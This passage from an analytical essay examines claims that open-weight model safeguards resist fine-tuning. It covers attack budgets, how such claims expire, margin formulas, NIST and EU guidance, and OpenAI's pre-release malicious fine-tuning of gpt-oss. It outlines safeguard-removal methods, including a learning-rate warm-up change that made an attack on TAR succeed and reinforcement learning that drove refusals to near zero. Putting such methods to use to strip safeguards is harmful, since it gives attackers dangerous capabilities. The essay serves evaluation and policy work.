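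| (no tester) | An outside laboratory that knew how the defence works ran all the attacks in October 2026. |
| (no exclusions) | Nobody tested direct edits, prefilling, merging with other models or longer runs. |
| (no expiry) | The claim lapses on 1 October 2027, or as soon as anyone publishes a successful attack within this budget. |

The rewritten claim has the advantage of being easy to dispute. One run within these limits that scores above 0.30 refutes it, whereas a developer could answer almost any objection to the original sentence by saying that "resistant" never meant immune.

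The budget can also be stated in dollars. By the earlier formula, one run processes 4.1 million tokens and uses about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which takes an H100 about six minutes and costs $0.27. All 650 runs take 64 GPU-hours and cost $174, not counting the cost of testing the attacked models. The developer could truthfully advertise that the safeguard had withstood 650 attacks or $174 of computing. Readers would probably react very differently to the two numbers, so the claim should include both.

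### What makes a claim lapse

If a laboratory did its work properly, its report that it ran 650 attacks in October 2026 and none succeeded will always be true. But people conclude from it that an attacker with this budget would probably fail, and several kinds of event can make that conclusion outdated.

A stronger attack is the most abrupt way for a claim to expire. One of the published attacks on TAR used a 30-step warm-up followed by a constant learning rate, and its results varied widely between runs. Qi and colleagues noticed that the model's gradients exploded in the first few steps. They lengthened the warm-up to 100 steps and gradually lowered the learning rate afterwards, and the attack then worked consistently with no more steps or data than before. An attacker who understands how a defence works can eliminate its whole safety margin in a day.

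Cheaper compute weakens a claim more slowly, and not always steadily. Better software and training methods reduce the compute an attack needs, but the rental price of an H100 rose by about 40% between January and October 2026.

A better public dataset matters most when a safeguard relies on the model lacking knowledge, because collecting the data is likely to cost an attacker far more than the computing. If someone publishes a good dataset, nearly all of the cost of an attack disappears for everyone. A claim about filtered training data should therefore name the best public dataset available at the time of the test.

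A safeguard also needs to be stronger when there is more to gain from removing it. A developer who applies last year's defence to a more capable model can't reuse last year's claim, even if the crossing budget is the same, because attackers will spend more to get at the new model's abilities. An old model can also become more valuable if people connect it to better search tools or learn to use it more effectively.

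### How long a tenfold margin lasts

For the gradual part of this decline, the date of expiry can be calculated. Let m be the safety margin, meaning the budget the safeguard is known to withstand divided by the budget of the attacker the claim is meant to stop. If the cost of an attack falls by a factor of r every year, the margin after t years is m / rᵗ. It runs out when this reaches 1, so

t = ln m / ln r

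| Yearly fall in the cost of an attack | Margin of 3 | Margin of 10 | Margin of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.0 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 0.6 years | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

The threefold rate is roughly what researchers have measured for pretraining. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. The uncertainty range was about five to 14 months. Even a five-month halving time is a factor of 5.3 a year, so sixfold is a pessimistic rate for compute alone. But the result is the same 1.3 years if the compute needed falls threefold a year while attackers' budgets double every year, since 3 × 2 = 6.

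Both rates are only proxies, because they describe how quickly the compute needed to train a model to a given ability falls, while an attacker starts from a finished model and tries to undo one property of it. Pretraining progress averages many small improvements, but a single idea, such as a longer warm-up, can break a particular defence. The rates also leave out the cost of data and skilled work, which may fall at a different speed. Better evidence would come from attacking the same released weights every year with the best methods available and recording the smallest budget that succeeds.

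In the invented example, testers spent $174. A developer who wants a tenfold margin can claim protection only against attackers who spend up to about $17. If attack costs fall threefold each year, that claim lasts until late 2028. If the claim instead expired after one year, a 3.3-fold margin would remain at expiry, or 1.7-fold if costs fell sixfold, to cover a moderately better attack. The tested budget could also be too low or too high a measure of the safeguard's strength, because the safeguard may withstand far more than anyone tried, or the search may have missed an attack that works for a dollar.

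### What official guidance asks for

Two public documents from 2025 call for parts of such a claim. One is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft of voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which took comments on it until 15 March 2025. The draft recommends that developers fine-tune a model when they measure its dangerous capabilities, and allow for any gap between their own effort and the effort a real attacker could make. It also recommends that they compare the expertise, resources and time of their red team, the people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, with those of a real attacker. If the red team has less, developers should make its task easier.

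In its draft, NIST suggests recording the red team's goal, members, expertise, resources, access and time, which would supply several parts of a bounded claim. It also suggests a margin of safety for what attackers may learn after release, which should be larger when the risk is more severe or less certain. NIST lists training that makes safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning as a possible mitigation, but warns that developers should rely on a mitigation only if they have evidence that it works. It also recommends regular transparency reports, for example with each major new version of a model, but that schedule would not account for a new attack on an old model.

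The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer to an expiring claim. It is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, published on 10 July 2025 according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Under its safety chapter, providers of models with "systemic risk" commit to safeguards that are sufficiently robust against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they release the model. Before release, they send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies why the risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which is in effect an expiry clause.

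Signatories also agree to update the report when one of those conditions occurs, when the model's capabilities change materially, after serious incidents, or when better evaluation methods cast doubt on the original tests. For their most capable models they provide an update at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting in the world haven't changed. A developer who has published a model's weights and hasn't changed them since could argue that this exception applies. It would still have to update the report after a material event, and a published attack that removes the safeguard would presumably count as one. The developer would first have to learn of the attack, and it would help to monitor public forums and software repositories, which the Code gives as examples of how to watch a released model.

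The Code's appendices require testing methods that match the capabilities of likely misusers, including fine-tuning, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they can't find any such evaluators after reasonable efforts.

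Neither the NIST practices nor the Code's measures specify how many steps, tokens or dollars of fine-tuning a safeguard has to withstand. Two developers could both call their safeguards "sufficiently robust" after tests that differed a thousandfold in compute, and outsiders would have no way of telling. Setting one number for models of every size would be hard, but requiring developers to publish the budget they tested against would be simple.

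Research on safety cases could help fill this gap. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one for an imaginary AI assistant. A red team estimates how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and the developer puts the estimate into a model of how many people that effort would deter. The developer repeats the process while the assistant is in use and responds when the estimated risk rises. Someone who has published a model's weights can also repeat the estimates, but has far fewer ways to respond to them.

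### When the weights are already public

If a signatory to the European Commission's Code finds that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the remedies include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. NIST points out that these options are severely limited once the weights are public, so a claim about an open-weight model can expire while copies of the model stay on people's computers.

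The lapse still has some practical effects. Companies that relied on the claim have to revise their risk assessments. The developer can't use the same defence to justify the next release without further tests. Platforms that host models can look for altered copies and remove some of them. People who work on other protections learn that they need to hurry. For biological weapons, NIST mentions one such protection, screening orders for synthetic DNA, which works the same way whether or not a model's safeguards have failed.

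Most of a claim's value therefore has to come before release, when the developer can still decide not to release the model. The developer needs to consider how long the safeguard has to last, and can then use the margin formula in reverse, since protection for T years requires a margin of rᵀ. Five years would require a margin of 243 at the threefold rate and almost 7,800 at the sixfold rate. Nobody has demonstrated margins close to these. The largest fine-tuning attack on filtered models used about 0.05% of the pretraining compute, so a margin of 7,800 over that attack would be about four times the compute used to pretrain the model.

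A shorter period may be enough if others will soon release equally capable models without the safeguard. Hossain and colleagues write that the best open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones. If so, a safeguard that lasts a year, with a margin between three and six, may cover most of the period in which removing it would give an attacker anything new. This reasoning is uncomfortable, though, because the developer is relying on someone else to make the dangerous release.

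Releasing in stages keeps the decision reversible for longer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers share a model more openly as it demonstrates safety, and withhold or restrict it where there are credible threats of misuse. NIST likewise suggests offering a model through an API before publishing its weights. Expiring claims would fit this process, since a developer could renew a claim once or twice before moving to the next stage. However, customers who fine-tune a model through an API can't edit its weights directly or work on it in private. To test attacks that depend on this access, the developer would have to give outside testers the weights and trust the testers not to leak them.

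### Whether bounded resistance is worth having

Defenders of bounded claims argue that such claims can be useful even when safeguards are imperfect. Qi and colleagues accept that defences which work against weaker threats may make attacks harder for some attackers, and may keep people from removing safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on ordinary data. The argument is strong for accidents, because a company training a model to answer billing questions won't search hundreds of configurations for the most harmful one and has no reason to design its training around a defence. A claim about accidental damage should also last much longer than one about attackers, because nobody is trying to defeat it.

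The case against such claims is that people hear more assurance than the evidence supports. Qi and colleagues warn that flawed evaluations can create a false sense of security and affect decisions about policy and deployment. People can drop the limits of even a well-tested claim as they repeat it, so that "withstood 1,000 steps of LoRA at these settings" becomes "tamper-resistant" in a press release. In a footnote, Qi and colleagues say that some defences may make attacks harder on average, which could be valuable, without improving worst-case security.

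The disagreement depends largely on whether the decision to release rests on the safeguard. If the model would be acceptable to release with no safeguards at all, any resistance is an added benefit, and overestimating it does limited harm. If the model is acceptable only because of the safeguard, the claim has to hold against the most capable attacker for as long as the model is dangerous. Second-party tests have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps of fine-tuning, which is far too few for that. A developer therefore has to find out what the model can do without the safeguard before deciding how much the safeguard matters.

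### Attacking the model before releasing it

OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe malicious fine-tuning, in which they made the model as dangerous as they could before its release. They assumed an attacker had technical expertise, strong training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. A seven-figure budget is at least 5,000 times the $174 in the invented example.

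They first removed the refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on tests of general ability. They then trained it in biology on public datasets, the company's own data and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors, and taught it to use a web browser while it worked. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles in a simulated computer environment.

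They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a High model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point better than o3 on one of the internal biology tests and worse on the others. It was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, but on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of the version OpenAI planned to release. Cybersecurity training hardly helped, and no version solved any of the realistic network exercises without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

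This kind of test has a big advantage over a tamper-resistance claim because it assumes that the attacker removes the safeguards, so a new way of removing them doesn't change the conclusion. The conclusion can still go out of date, because it depends on how much ability the testers managed to draw out of the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were fairly small, that their tools were simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology documents that the company had filtered out of pretraining. They published only an outline of their method to avoid helping attackers, which also makes it hard for others to check the result or express it in steps and tokens.

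The comparison with other open models is less certain than the comparison with o3, because Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune those models maliciously and so underestimated their worst case. But it will probably hold up over time, since each capable open model that others release makes gpt-oss a smaller addition to the risk. The group warns that if every developer asks only whether its model adds much to what is already available, a series of small steps could take open models to High or beyond without any single release looking irresponsible. They therefore want developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

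They also expect the method to stop producing reassuring results. If capabilities keep growing at a similar pace, they write, even small open models may reach High, and continued safe releases would then probably need new methods, including ways to prevent people from fine-tuning a model towards certain tasks. A developer could then no longer cite its model's weakness as evidence of safety, and would have to keep the weights private or rely on a safeguard whose budget and expiry date it was willing to publish.
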